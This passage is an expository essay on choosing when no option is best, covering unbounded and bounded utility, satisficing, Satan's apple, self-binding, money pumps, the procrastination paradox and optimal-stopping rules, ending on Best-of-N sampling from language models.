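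When both players use strategies of this kind, however, their strategies do not settle who wins. If either player's number is held fixed, the other's is higher with probability 1, so the expected payoff depends on whose number one averages over first. Capraro and Scarsini dealt with this by taking a weighted average over the possible orders. Khan and colleagues allowed every consistent way of combining the two strategies, and found that any division of the payoff can then occur in equilibrium. Only three of these divisions are limits of games with finitely many numbers: a win for Ann, a win for Bob, and a tie. Khan and colleagues suggested that either the players are equally good at naming large integers or one is better.

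No one could carry out such a strategy by tossing coins, because any procedure certain to end gives at least one integer a positive probability. But the suggestion fits Armstrong's duel between finite reasoners, in which a player who answers keeps the prize if the other never does. The commenters on *Higher than the most high* therefore spent much of their time discussing what counts as naming a number. One would have allowed towers of repeated powers but not values of the busy beaver function, which grows too fast for any program to compute.

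### Choosing when nothing is best

Casebash thought that perfect rationality is impossible when there is no best option. Some philosophers go further. In John Pollock's well-known example, a wine lover owns a bottle of EverBetter wine, which improves every day. Pollock thought the owner could rationally drink it on any day when it was good enough. Kraay (2013) reports in *Can God Satisfice?* that Roy Sorensen replied that there is "no permissible alternative" in this case. Sorensen's verdict is consistent, but it doesn't help the owner decide when to drink the wine, because it rules out drinking it after fifty years as well as on the first day.

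Arntzenius and colleagues preferred to rank the choices rather than ask which one is rational. A ranking distinguishes the first day from the fiftieth year, but it does not determine where the agent should stop. They acknowledged that it remains puzzling what would cause someone to ask for one lifespan rather than another, and compared the puzzle to Buridan's ass, the donkey that stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and must simply go to one of them. The comparison suits bounded utility better than unbounded utility, because the donkey loses nothing by picking arbitrarily and only an agent with bounded utility can make its loss as small as it likes.

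A third answer is that the agent should satisfice, meaning that it should take an option that meets a set standard rather than look for the best. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s because people lack the information and computing power to find the best option. Here the agent knows which options are better, so satisficing needs a different defence. Michael Slote offered one using an imagined fountain of youth that gives more life and happiness the closer one stands to it, although there is no closest position. Kraay reports that Slote considered standing at some distances less than ideally rational but not irrational. Bruce Langtry argued that a theory that recommends picking some good option from an endless series of better ones should not also condemn every option in the series. Other philosophers remain unconvinced, including David Schmidtz, who held that a choice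 is rational only if the agent sees no clearly better reasons for an alternative it has given up.

Satisficing also requires a standard for what counts as good enough. If the standard is a fixed amount of utility, every option may fall short of it. Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, described an agent that values money linearly, regards $77 as good enough, and receives a blank cheque for any amount below $77. No permitted amount is good enough and none is best, so the standard provides no guidance. A near-best rule still gives guidance, since $76.99 is within a cent of the supremum.

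Rubio rejected standards that depend on the other options, partly because they conflict with a principle named after the economist Amartya Sen. Sen's principle is that an acceptable option remains acceptable when other options are removed. Rubio combined it with the rule that one should never take the worst option when there is another. Together, they rule out every answer in a no-best-option problem. In the game of naming a number below 1, for example, removing every answer below 0.999 makes 0.999 the worst option left, so it is unacceptable. By Sen's principle, it was also unacceptable before the others were removed. The same argument applies to any other answer.

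An agent that finds any answer acceptable must therefore break one of the two rules. A near-best rule with a fixed tolerance obeys Sen's principle, though Rubio's objection suggests otherwise. Removing options can lower the supremum but never raise it, so a remaining option that was within ε of the old supremum is also within ε of the new one. But the rule sometimes permits the worst option. With a tolerance of 0.001, an agent that can choose only between utilities of 0.9995 and 0.9999 may take either.

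It seems more sensible to use the tolerance only when there is no best option, and to avoid the worst option even then. An agent that does this will always take 0.9999 over 0.9995 when those are the only options. It breaks Sen's principle, since it might have accepted 0.9995 in the full game. But the violation has a good explanation, because removing the other options makes 0.9999 the best one.

Even so, a fixed tolerance can be too lenient. Rubio described someone in a multiverse so good that killing everyone within reach would still leave it above any reasonable threshold. If utility is bounded and this multiverse is already close to the bound, the killings might lower utility by less than 0.001. The agent would take the best option if there were one, but if there were none, a tolerance of 0.001 could permit the killings. The agent could instead set its tolerance as a fraction of the difference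 between its worst option and the supremum. It would then break Sen's principle for a less convincing reason, because adding a terrible option would widen the range and make mediocre options acceptable.

### Could a perfect being create a world that is not the best?

Philosophers of religion have tested these ideas on a chooser with unlimited knowledge and power. William Rowe argued that if there is a better world for every world God could create, then no perfect being could create a world at all. His main premise was that if an omniscient being creates a world when it could have created a better one, a morally better being is possible. He supported this premise by arguing that a being that knowingly does less good than it could falls short of the best possible being. *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds* (2006) notes that Rowe admitted he was far from proving the premise.

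Not everyone accepts that there is no best world. Klaas Kraay proposed that the best world would be a multiverse containing every universe worth creating and no others. *In Defense of No Best World* (Rubio 2019) objects that adding more copies of the good universes, or trivially different ones if exact copies are impossible, would improve this multiverse. Most of the debate about Rowe's argument, though, assumes that every world could be better.

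Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder defended a creator they called Jove. Jove sets aside the unacceptable worlds, such as those in which some people's lives are not worth living. He numbers the rest from the worst upwards and lets a random device pick one, which is world 777. Juno uses an identical device and gets world 999. Her world is better, but she is no better than Jove, because neither controlled the result. Thor deliberately creates world 888 because it is better than world 777. Jove could have reasoned the same way, but he noticed that this would lead him from 888 to 999 and onwards for ever. He would then create nothing, which is worse than creating any acceptable world.

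The random device is not essential to the story. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder pointed out that Jove would need a second device to choose the first, and a third to choose the second, so at some point he has to pick arbitrarily. They concluded that he might as well have picked world 777 himself. This fits the earlier result that choosing at random does not help when the supremum is finite.

Rowe replied that Thor has a higher standard, because he refuses to settle for anything below world 888. In *The Real Problem of No Best World*, Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1996) asked what reason Thor could have for drawing the line there. A fondness for the number 888 would not make him morally better. He also could not justify stopping at 888 by saying that it is better than 887, since 889 is better than 888. Thor would need a principle that is reasonable to stop at even though there are stricter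 ones. Rowe would need infinitely many such principles, each stricter than the last, because otherwise Jove could adopt the strictest. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder saw no reason to believe that there are infinitely many.

If the goodness of worlds is bounded, one such series has a principle for each tolerance ε, which rejects every world more than ε below the supremum. Each principle leaves infinitely many worlds to choose from, and halving ε gives a stricter one. If goodness has no upper limit, all of these principles reject every world. A bound on goodness therefore makes Thor's higher standard easier to describe, but it also limits how much better his world can be. If Jove's world is within ε of the supremum, Thor's can be better by at most ε. It remains open whether it is reasonable to stop at one tolerance when a stricter one would have no downside.

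Van Inwagen used the story of Susan and the Devil against Rowe. He argued that Susan could obviously have picked a smaller probability whatever she said, and that this obviously has no bearing on whether she is a perfect mother. At most, the duty to do the most good one can applies when there is a most good one can do. This is convincing if Susan picks one in a trillion, but much less so if she picks one in two. Since a smaller number was available in both cases, the difference must lie in how much safety she gave up. Her choice can therefore count against her even if the mere existence of a better answer does not.

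Kraay thought that satisficing could not rescue the perfect being even if it is rational for people. A choice can be permissible even if some possible agent could surpass the one who made it. On Slote's account, for instance, two people may both choose rationally while one of them comes closer to the ideal. A near-best choice does not remove this difficulty, since another agent could always have used a smaller tolerance. This is a serious problem for a perfect being, which by definition nothing could surpass. Susan needs only an answer that she can defend, and she can defend an answer of one in a trillion without showing that no mother could have given a better one.

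## Choices offered one at a time, and the risk of never stopping

Susan answers the Devil only once. An agent that can put off its answer also risks never giving one. The main danger for Armstrong's paper-clip machine is that it never turns off, because it can always inspect its work once more. Having no best option does it little harm, since turning off after enough inspections is nearly as good as any other option.

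Having no best option and never stopping are separate problems. An agent that must name a number below 1, where larger is better, has no best option but can still stop. Other agents have a best plan but fail to follow it because they make their choices one at a time.

### Wine, a game in Hell and a bargain in Purgatory

Pollock asked in a 1983 paper, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, when the owner of EverBetter wine, which improves every day, should drink it. An owner who waits whenever tomorrow's wine will be better never drinks it. This puzzle arises even when utility is bounded. Suppose drinking the wine on day n is worth n/(n + 1) and never drinking it is worth 0. Drinking it is then worth 0.9 on day 9 and 0.99 on day 99, and the value keeps rising without ever reaching 1.

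Edward Gracely's "Devil's offer" (1988) adds an element of chance. A woman in Hell may play a single game. If she wins, she goes to Heaven for ever, and if she loses, she stays in Hell for ever. Her chance of winning is 1/2 if she plays today, 2/3 tomorrow, 3/4 the day after, and so on. On day 365 it is about 0.99727, and waiting one more day adds about 0.000007. Gracely gave Heaven infinite value, so even this tiny improvement outweighs another day of suffering. Infinite value therefore does some work, but the puzzle survives without it. Give Heaven a utility of 1 and Hell 0, and suppose that the woman cares only about where she ends up. Waiting another day still always improves her chance, and waiting for ever still leaves her in Hell. (If each day's wait cost her a fixed amount of utility, the gain would eventually be too small to justify it.)

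In "Trumped", a puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, a fictional Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell, after which he will return to Purgatory for ever. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so Donald accepts. When he leaves Hell the next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he spends another day in Hell right away. Donald accepts this deal and every later one, and so spends eternity in Hell.

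If a day in Heaven counts as 1 and a day in Hell as −1, accepting n deals and then stopping is worth 2n − n = n, which has no upper limit. But the puzzle also arises when utility is bounded. If n deals were worth n/(n + 1) and eternity in Hell were worth −1, each extra deal would still be an improvement, and accepting them all would still be the worst plan.

Arntzenius and colleagues thought Donald's mistake was judging each deal without considering which later deals he would accept. A day in Hell is worth accepting for two days in Heaven only if he eventually reaches Heaven. They added that he would need facts not given in the story, such as whether God would make another offer after a refusal. They then devised a harder puzzle, in which thinking ahead does not obviously help.

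### Satan's apple

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices and lets Eve take whichever she likes. If she takes finitely many, there is no penalty. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Either way, she eats what she has taken. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) made the first slice half the apple, worth 1/2, and the second a quarter, worth 1/4, with each later slice half the size of the one before. Meacham set the loss from expulsion at 10, but a loss of 2 is enough to outweigh the whole apple, which is worth 1.

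| Eve takes | Value of the apple she eats | Cost of expulsion | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the first slice | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| the first ten slices | 1,023/1,024 | 0 | 0.999 |
| the first n slices | 1 − 2^(−n) | 0 | 1 − 2^(−n) |
| every slice except the first | 1/2 | 2 | −1.5 |
| every slice | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Eve's utility always lies between −2 and 1. Satan advises her to consider the first slice on its own. If she takes only finitely many of the others, the first slice gives her an extra 1/2 without penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave anyway, and the first slice still gives her an extra 1/2. The same reasoning applies to every other slice. Taking each slice therefore dominates refusing it, meaning that it is better whatever she does about the rest. But if Eve takes every slice, she gets −1, which is worse than taking nothing.

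This problem could not arise with finitely many slices. If there were 20 slices and Eve would be expelled for taking all of them, Satan's argument would fail if she took the other 19, because taking the last slice would then get her expelled. When there are infinitely many slices, no single slice turns a finite number into an infinite one.

Arntzenius and colleagues argued that Satan's conclusion does not follow if Eve has to decide about all the slices at once. They compared her choice with choosing an outfit for a party. Suppose your green trousers go better than any others with every combination of shoes, socks and other items. If you have finitely many outfits, one must be best, and it must include the green trousers, because any outfit without them would be better with them. This reasoning depends on there being a best outfit. Eve has no best plan, because she can improve on any finite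 number of slices by adding one more. She therefore has an ordinary no-best-option problem with a supremum of 1, and the first ten slices bring her within 0.001 of it.

### Binding, and what happens without it

Suppose instead that Satan offers the slices in turn. In Meacham's version, the first offer comes after a minute and each later one comes after half the previous wait, so Eve has answered every offer within two minutes. If she can bind herself at the start, she is in much the same position as when she decides about all the slices at once. She could commit to taking the first million slices and no others. There is no best commitment, but many are very good.

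The commitment has to be extremely reliable. Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that independent lapses would ruin it, however improbable each one was. If Eve has a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later slice against her plan, then with probability 1 she will take infinitely many. She would be safe if her chance of a lapse halved with every offer, because the chances would then have a finite sum, and with probability 1 she would lapse only finitely often.

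People usually want to bind themselves because they expect their desires to change, as Ulysses did when he sailed towards the Sirens. Eve's desires never change, but binding herself is still valuable to her.

If Eve cannot bind herself, what she should do depends on how she expects each choice to affect later ones. If she is sure that taking the first slice would cause her to take all the others, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse it, since 0 is better than −1. But if she is sure that her choice will have no influence on later choices, she should take the first slice, since it adds 1/2 to whatever she will get otherwise. The same goes for every later slice. Arntzenius and colleagues accepted the consequence that rationality requires Eve to get herself expelled. Resolving to stop after a million slices doesn't help, because she can change her mind when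 Satan offers the next one, and has a good reason to.

To make this verdict easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replaced Eve's choices with those of infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, who each want what is best for Eve and decide about one slice. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others decide, and whatever they decide, Eve is better off with slice 37, so adviser 37 should tell her to take it. The same reasoning applies to every other adviser. They concluded that agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". The comparison is only partly convincing, because no adviser controls the others' decisions, whereas Eve makes every decision herself, though not all at the same time.

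Meacham objected that this conclusion excuses standard decision theory too easily. If Eve can bind herself, she has more options, so she faces a different decision problem. The theory's good results in that problem do not make up for the disaster in the original one. Meacham added that omniscience would be useful too, but that is no reason to ignore a theory's bad results for agents who are not omniscient.

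He accepted that a theory is not at fault if no theory could avoid the disaster without binding the agent. But some theories can, including what he called cohesive decision theory, under which an agent always does what it would have wanted at the outset to bind itself to do. The agent needs neither a prior plan nor special willpower.

Applying this to Eve is difficult because no plan is best from her initial point of view. Meacham therefore allowed any plan close enough to the supremum. With a tolerance of 0.001, she may take the first n slices for any n from 10 up. However many slices she has already taken, taking the next one is part of some acceptable plan. She can therefore go on for ever without making a choice that the theory forbids, even though taking every slice is not an acceptable plan. Meacham noted that his theory permits Eve to stop but does not require it. Michael Bratman,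 David Gauthier and Edward McClennen had proposed stricter rules, which require her to stop if she has settled on a stopping point in advance. A near-best rule for sequences of choices seems to need a similar requirement, so that the agent picks one good plan and keeps to it.

Meacham conceded that his theory, cohesive decision theory, has awkward results of its own. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar. Her best plan is to go there and not drink, so the theory implies that she should go even if she believes she will drink once she arrives.

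Eve also has a cruder solution. Because her utility has an upper bound, the gains from successive slices must shrink towards 0. If she ignores any gain below one millionth, she will take the first 19 slices and refuse the rest, without binding herself. This rule would not help Donald if every deal were worth a full unit to him. It would also serve Eve badly if Satan offered her two million slices worth half a millionth each, with no penalty for taking them all. She would refuse every one and miss out on a whole apple.

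### The drop at the limit

In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek use Satan's apple as their main example of discontinuity at infinity. The plans of taking the first ten slices, the first hundred, the first thousand and so on converge to the plan of taking every slice, because they agree with it for more and more slices. Their utilities approach 1, but the utility of taking every slice is −1.

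Eve lacks a best plan only because of this drop. Any infinite sequence of plans has a subsequence that converges to a plan Eve can also choose, so her set of plans is compact. By the extreme value theorem, one of them would be best if utility never suddenly dropped at a limit.

In Satan's apple, the drop comes from Satan's penalty for taking infinitely many slices. "Rouble trouble", another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, produces a drop without such a penalty. At noon, a bank offers Donald roubles 1 to 10 on condition that he burns rouble 1. At 12:30 it offers him the next ten if he burns rouble 2, and so on, with offers coming ever faster until one o'clock. He gains nine roubles from each offer he accepts, so after accepting n offers he has 9n. But if he accepts them all, he has none at one o'clock, because he has burned every rouble by then. Capping the value of money would not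 help him, because accepting every offer is worse than accepting just one as long as his utility always increases with the number of roubles he has.

A cap does help if it comes from discounting the future. Suppose that in "Trumped" each day matters 1 per cent less to Donald than the day before. His utility then lies between −99 and 99, and there can be no sudden drop at a limit, because two plans that agree for long enough have almost the same utility. After n deals, accepting one more replaces his first day in Heaven with a day in Hell and adds three days in Heaven at the end of his stay. This is an improvement exactly when

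0.99^(2n) × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99²) > 2

The condition holds for n up to 19, so Donald accepts 20 deals and refuses the twenty-first. He spends 20 days in Hell and then 40 in Heaven. This is his best plan, and he can follow it without binding himself to it in advance.

Eve could not adopt this kind of utility function without changing what she wants, because she cares whether the total number of slices she takes is finite, and no finite sequence of choices determines that.

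Bartha and colleagues also drew a conclusion about money pumps, in which an agent pays for a series of swaps and ends up where it started. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes an academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges the academic $20 for each swap to a preferred contract. After three swaps, the academic has the original contract back and is $60 poorer. Such cases seem to show that circular preferences are irrational.

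A money pump also works on Eve, even though her preferences are not circular, since she prefers plans with higher utility. Satan could charge her half of what each slice is worth, which adds up to 1/2. Once she had taken them all, he could charge her almost 1 to take back the apple and let her return to the Garden. She would agree because the exchange is worth 1 to her, and she would end up with no apple and nearly 1.5 units worse off. Bartha and colleagues concluded that money-pump arguments are invalid unless the puzzle has a solution, since Eve's preferences have no obvious defect. A defender of these arguments could reply that Satan needs infinitely many swaps, while the dean needs only three.

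Bartha and colleagues considered having Eve deliberate in stages. She starts with some probability of taking each slice, given that she has taken all the earlier ones, and raises or lowers it according to how good taking the slice looks. If she is certain to stop somewhere, taking the next slice looks good and the probabilities rise. If she is almost certain to take everything that is left, refusing looks better and they fall. Bartha and colleagues proved that the probabilities can stop changing only when each one is 0 or 1. Eve may therefore settle on taking ten slices and no more. But this is stable only because the procedure can never raise a probability that is already 0, so it gives her no real reason to refuse the eleventh slice.

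### Failure with only two levels of utility

In a footnote, Arntzenius and colleagues described Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on each of an infinite series of occasions. He wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often and nothing otherwise, so his utility is either 1 or 0. He has many best plans, such as always saying "1" or saying it every other time. But he cannot commit himself to a plan, and he is certain that no answer will influence his later ones. Since a single answer never decides whether he says "1" infinitely often, he is indifferent each time, and he says "0" on every occasion and wins nothing.

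Fred's game has the same discontinuity as Eve's. Saying "0" a thousand times, or a million times, and then "1" forever wins the prize. As the number of zeros grows, these winning plans converge to saying "0" forever, which loses.

Arntzenius and colleagues thought that the story needs more detail before anyone can call Fred irrational. If he could have formed an intention at the start to say "1" every time, he was irrational not to, because it would have made him more likely to win. If he could not form it, or formed it and was unlucky, none of his decisions was irrational. They acknowledged that others would call the whole sequence of answers irrational even if no single answer was. They rejected this view because an agent only faces particular decisions at particular times, so a rule about whole sequences could not motivate it. This reply is less persuasive for Fred than for Eve, because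 Eve would have to give up some apple to follow such a rule, while Fred could say "1" every time without giving anything up.

Fred's indifference allows him to fail but gives him no reason to. In the procrastination paradox, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2013, the agents fail because of an argument that looks sound. There is one agent for each day, without end, and each can press a button. An agent gets utility 1 if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise, so pressing guarantees the best possible result. But each agent presses only if it cannot prove that a later agent will.

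The first agent knows that the second follows the same rule, and will therefore either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. Because the first agent trusts the second agent's proofs, it concludes that someone will press the button after today, and does not press it. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. If there were a last day, the last agent would press the button because it could not prove that anyone would press it later.

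The paradox arose from research on how an AI system could trust the reasoning of a more intelligent successor it had built. The flaw is in this trust, not in the utilities. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, discussed an infinite series of mathematical theories constructed by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Each theory proves that the next is sound, meaning that everything the next one proves is true. The theories are consistent, so none of them proves a contradiction, but they are not sound. Similarly, the agents' belief that someone will press the button later is false, but no number of days without a press would contradict it. Fallenstein's alternative was a series of sound theories, each of which proves only that the next is consistent.

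The agents would also escape the paradox if they were slightly less confident. An agent that sees even a tiny chance that nobody will press later does better to press now, because it gains nothing by waiting. The owner of EverBetter wine does gain something by waiting, so if he saw a tiny chance of never drinking it, he would open the bottle only once the daily improvement was too small to justify the risk.

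## When to stop a search that costs something

A cost of waiting can also give the owner of EverBetter wine a reason to open the bottle, and he can often use that cost to calculate exactly when.

Suppose the result of a search is worth between 0 and 1, and every step reduces that value by at least c. A search of n steps is then worth at most 1 − nc. If n is greater than 1/c, this is less than 0, so the agent would do better to stop at once. If c is 0.01, for example, the agent can ignore every plan of more than 100 steps. One of the remaining plans must be best, because there are only finitely many of them.

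The argument depends on both the cap and the cost. If each step added 1 unit of utility without limit and cost 0.5, the agent would never have a reason to stop. The argument also limits a search already under way. An agent that holds a result worth 0.95 can gain at most 0.05 more, so if each step costs 0.01, it should never plan more than five further steps.

### A worked example

Suppose the result after n steps is worth 1 − 1/(n + 1), and each step subtracts 0.0001 from the total. The agent can rule out plans of more than 10,000 steps, but the best plan is much shorter.

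| Steps | Value of the result | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.8991 |
| 49 | 0.98 | 0.0049 | 0.9751 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |
| 199 | 0.995 | 0.0199 | 0.9751 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 0.0999 | 0.8991 |
| 9,999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0 |

Step n improves the result by

1/n − 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n(n + 1))

The 99th step adds 1/9,900, slightly more than it costs, and the 100th adds 1/10,100, slightly less. The agent should stop after 99 steps, with a net value of 0.9801. The exact stopping point matters little, since stopping after half or twice as many steps loses only about 0.005.

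The agent stops 0.01 short of the upper bound, and 0.01 is the square root of the cost per step. If steps cost a hundredth as much, it would take 999 of them and stop 0.001 short. When steps had no cost, any tolerance was arbitrary because a stricter one had no downside. Here a stricter tolerance requires more steps, each with a cost, so one tolerance is best. The agent also doesn't need to commit in advance to a stopping point. After 99 steps, it can't recover the cost of the steps it has taken, and the next step would cost more than it gained.

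Looking one step ahead is enough in this example because each step adds less than the one before, but it isn't always enough. Suppose each step subtracts 0.01 from the agent's utility, the first 20 achieve nothing, and the 21st finishes the job and adds 1. An agent that considers only the next step gives up immediately and misses a net gain of 0.79. To avoid this, the agent has to compare whole plans, but it never has to look more than 100 steps ahead.

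### Where a cost does not help

In Armstrong's games, Omega makes up for whatever the agent loses while deciding, so c is 0 and 1/c no longer limits the number of steps.

The limit can also disappear if the cost per step shrinks. Suppose step n adds 2^(−n) to the result and costs 4^(−n). Every step adds more than it costs, so the net value keeps rising toward 2/3 without reaching it, and no number of steps is best. Satan's timetable for the apple slices has a similar effect. Each slice is worth half as much as the one before, but Eve also waits half as long for it. If each minute of waiting reduces her utility by a fixed amount and the first slice is worth the wait, so are all the others.

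A search still has a best stopping point when the cost of each step shrinks, as long as the total cost eventually exceeds the most the search can gain. Suppose step n adds 2^(−n) and costs 0.01/n. The gains always total less than 1, and the total cost eventually exceeds 1, though this takes more than 10^43 steps. The best stopping point is after nine steps, because the tenth adds 0.00098 and costs 0.001.

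An agent whose utility is bounded when costs are included cannot lose a fixed amount of utility at every step forever, because its losses would eventually pass the lower bound. The argument for stopping still works if the costs can add up to more than 1, the most that the search could gain. But an agent that soon has no utility left to lose may have no reason to stop searching.

A cost per step also doesn't help if a single step offers infinitely many options. If naming any number below 1 costs an agent 0.01, its net utility has a supremum of 0.99, and no answer attains it. A cost per digit works better. If each digit after the decimal point costs 0.0001, the best answer is 0.9999, with a net utility of 0.9995, because a fifth nine would add 0.00009 and cost 0.0001. There are only finitely many answers of each length, so the limit on steps leaves a finite list. This supports casebash's view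 that some answer is best once speaking takes time and the agent isn't compensated for that time.

Impatience can give a searcher a reason to stop, just as a fee can. Suppose that drinking the wine on day n is worth n/(n + 1), as before, but each day of delay takes 1 per cent off its value to the owner. He should then drink it on day 9 or day 10, which are equally good at about 0.82. After that, the wine improves by less than 1 per cent a day, which is too little to make up for the delay. As with Donald's discounted days in Heaven, impatience removes the sudden drop at the limit.

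### Random offers and reservation values

In most searches, the agent does not know what the next step will bring. George Stigler, in *The Economics of Information* (1961), considered a buyer who asks several sellers for their prices. If prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest of n prices is 1/(n + 1) on average. A buyer who values the good at 1 therefore gains 1 − 1/(n + 1) on average, as in the worked example. If each enquiry costs 0.0001, the buyer should ask 99 sellers.

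That answer assumes that the buyer fixes the number of enquiries in advance. It is better to decide after each one, because a lucky early find makes the rest unnecessary. Suppose an agent holds an offer worth y and can pay c to see another, whose unknown value is X. The new offer improves on the old one by X − y if it is better, and by nothing otherwise. The reservation value, z, is the value of y at which the expected improvement exactly equals the cost:

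c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

E stands for the average over all the values X might take. An agent should keep searching until it holds at least z.

If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a new offer beats z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − z)/2 on average. The expected improvement is therefore (1 − z)²/2. As the textbook chapter *Applications. Markov Models* derives, setting this equal to c gives

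z = 1 − √(2c)

for costs up to 1/2. When c is 0.005, z is 0.9. One offer in ten is good enough, so the search takes 10 draws on average and costs 0.05. The accepted offer is worth 0.95 on average, which leaves a net value of 0.9. It is no coincidence that this equals z, since an agent at the reservation value is indifferent between keeping its offer and searching afresh. An agent that had to fix the number of draws in advance would choose 13 and get about 0.864.

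The limit of 1/c steps now applies to the average length of the search. At a cost of 0.005 per draw, no plan that takes more than 200 draws on average is worth starting. A particular search may still last longer, but with a reservation value of 0.9 the probability is less than one in a billion. An agent that has seen 50 bad offers in a row has spent 0.25, but it should still wait for an offer of at least 0.9 because its prospects are the same as they were at the start.

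For the same reason, it makes no difference whether the agent can go back to an earlier offer. The reservation value stays the same throughout, so an offer that was too low when it came is still too low. (This assumes that the agent knows how offers are distributed and that they never run out.)

As c falls towards 0, z rises towards 1 and the average number of draws, 1/√(2c), grows without limit. If looking is free, the agent never stops, because it rejects everything below 1 and every offer is below 1. Impatience also gives the agent a reason to stop, even if looking is free. If each draw takes a day and the agent values everything 1 per cent less for each day of delay, it should accept the first offer above about 0.868.

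The economist John McCall applied such a rule to unemployment in 1970. *Comparative Statics in Multicriteria Search Models* (Safak, 2020) describes McCall's job seeker, who lives forever, knows the distribution of wages, and accepts any offer above a "reservation wage". Safak showed that a threshold rule is still best when jobs differ in several respects, provided that a utility function combines them into one number, so the rule can be used for utilities as well as wages.

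### When the options differ

So far, every offer has come from the same source, and each search has cost the same. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved the problem for sources that differ. In his model, a searcher called Pandora has several closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and its own probabilities for the reward inside. She can open them in any order and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best reward she has found.

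Weitzman's rule gives each box a reservation value, calculated from the same equation as before. Pandora always opens the closed box with the highest reservation value next. She stops when the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. The rule is convenient because each reservation value depends only on its own box, so Pandora doesn't have to work out every possible order, which soon becomes impractical as the number of boxes grows.

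The best order can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, a firm is considering two technologies and will use at most one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. Weitzman also included delays and interest, but the point is easier to see without them. On its own, alpha is worth 62.5 and omega only 28. Yet the reservation values are 70 for alpha, since

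0.5 × (100 − 70) = 15

and 140 for omega, since

0.2 × (240 − 140) = 20

The firm should therefore try omega first. If omega succeeds, the firm doesn't have to pay for alpha, and if it fails, the firm can still try alpha. This plan is worth 78, while starting with alpha is worth 75. With Weitzman's delays and interest included, starting with omega is still better, but only by 56.3 to 55.9.

A reservation value doesn't depend on how bad the bad outcomes are, because Pandora can always discard them. Weitzman therefore concluded that it is often best to start with a long shot. A cap on utility can reverse this advice. If the firm has no use for savings above 100, omega's prize is worth 100 rather than 240, and its reservation value falls from 140 to 0. The firm should then develop alpha and stop there, whether alpha saves 100 or 55.

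The rule is also easy to apply to a search for a single thing, such as a lost key, that is worth 1 if found and 0 if not. A place that costs c to search and contains the key with probability p has a reservation value of 1 − c/p. The agent should start with the place that has the highest p/c. If c is greater than p, the place isn't worth searching.

Weitzman warned that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions. If the firm could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha. If opening one box revealed something about the others, the best order could become very complicated. He also expected an agent with a curved utility function to prefer less risky boxes. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) gives an example in which Weitzman's rule performs arbitrarily badly because it opens the box with a slightly higher reservation value first, even though the other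 box is about to expire.

### Offers without an upper limit

A cap on utility guarantees a limit on how long it is worth continuing a search that uses up resources, but many searches without a cap have such a limit too. If the result of n steps is worth √n and each step uses resources worth 0.01, the best plan is to take 2,500 steps. The result is then worth 50, and the agent keeps 25 after subtracting the resources used.

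Random offers can also have no upper limit. Suppose every offer is at least 1, and the probability that it exceeds x is 1/x^1.5. The average offer is 3. The expected amount by which an offer exceeds z is 2/√z, so if each draw costs 0.1, the reservation value is 400. Only one offer in 8,000 is that good, so the agent pays 800 on average before it finds one. The offers it accepts are worth 1,200 on average, so its average net gain is 400.

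The equation for z has a solution whenever the average offer is finite, but not when it is infinite. For example, if each draw is a prize from the St Petersburg game, the expected improvement from one more draw is infinite however much the agent already holds, so the agent should always pay for another. Bounded utility prevents this and so guarantees a stopping rule, but it isn't necessary, because a finite average is enough.

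Offers without a limit raise a technical difficulty. Several researchers solved the search problem almost simultaneously in 1960 and 1961, but the usual proofs also require the average of the squared offers to be finite (Ferguson and Klass, 2010, *House-Hunting Without Second Moments*). In the example above, that average is infinite. Herbert Robbins showed in 1970 that accepting the first offer above z is still best among rules whose expected losses are finite.

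Ferguson and Klass proved that this restriction is necessary. Whenever the average square of the offers is infinite, there is a rule that is certain to stop but has both infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses. Its expected value is undefined, so it can't be compared with z. They therefore imagined the agent repeating the whole search many times and judged each rule by its average payoff. Under any rule whose expected value is undefined in this way, that average falls without limit. By that standard, accepting the first offer above z is still best. This problem doesn't arise when offers are bounded, because their squares are bounded too.

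### How many answers to take from a language model

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so users can sample several answers and keep the best. Each answer takes time and computing power. A second model, called a reward model, scores the answers. The usual method, Best-of-N, samples a fixed number and returns the one with the highest score. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each answer as one of Pandora's boxes.

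To compare scores with costs, Kalayci and colleagues converted them into utilities between 0 and 1. They set a benchmark, κ, at the estimated 99th percentile of the scores for that question. An answer with score v has a utility of

2e^v/(e^v + e^κ)

if v is below κ, and 1 otherwise. An answer that scores one point below the benchmark is worth about 0.54. This is a flat cap, and about one answer in 100 reaches it, so the search would end even if answers were free.

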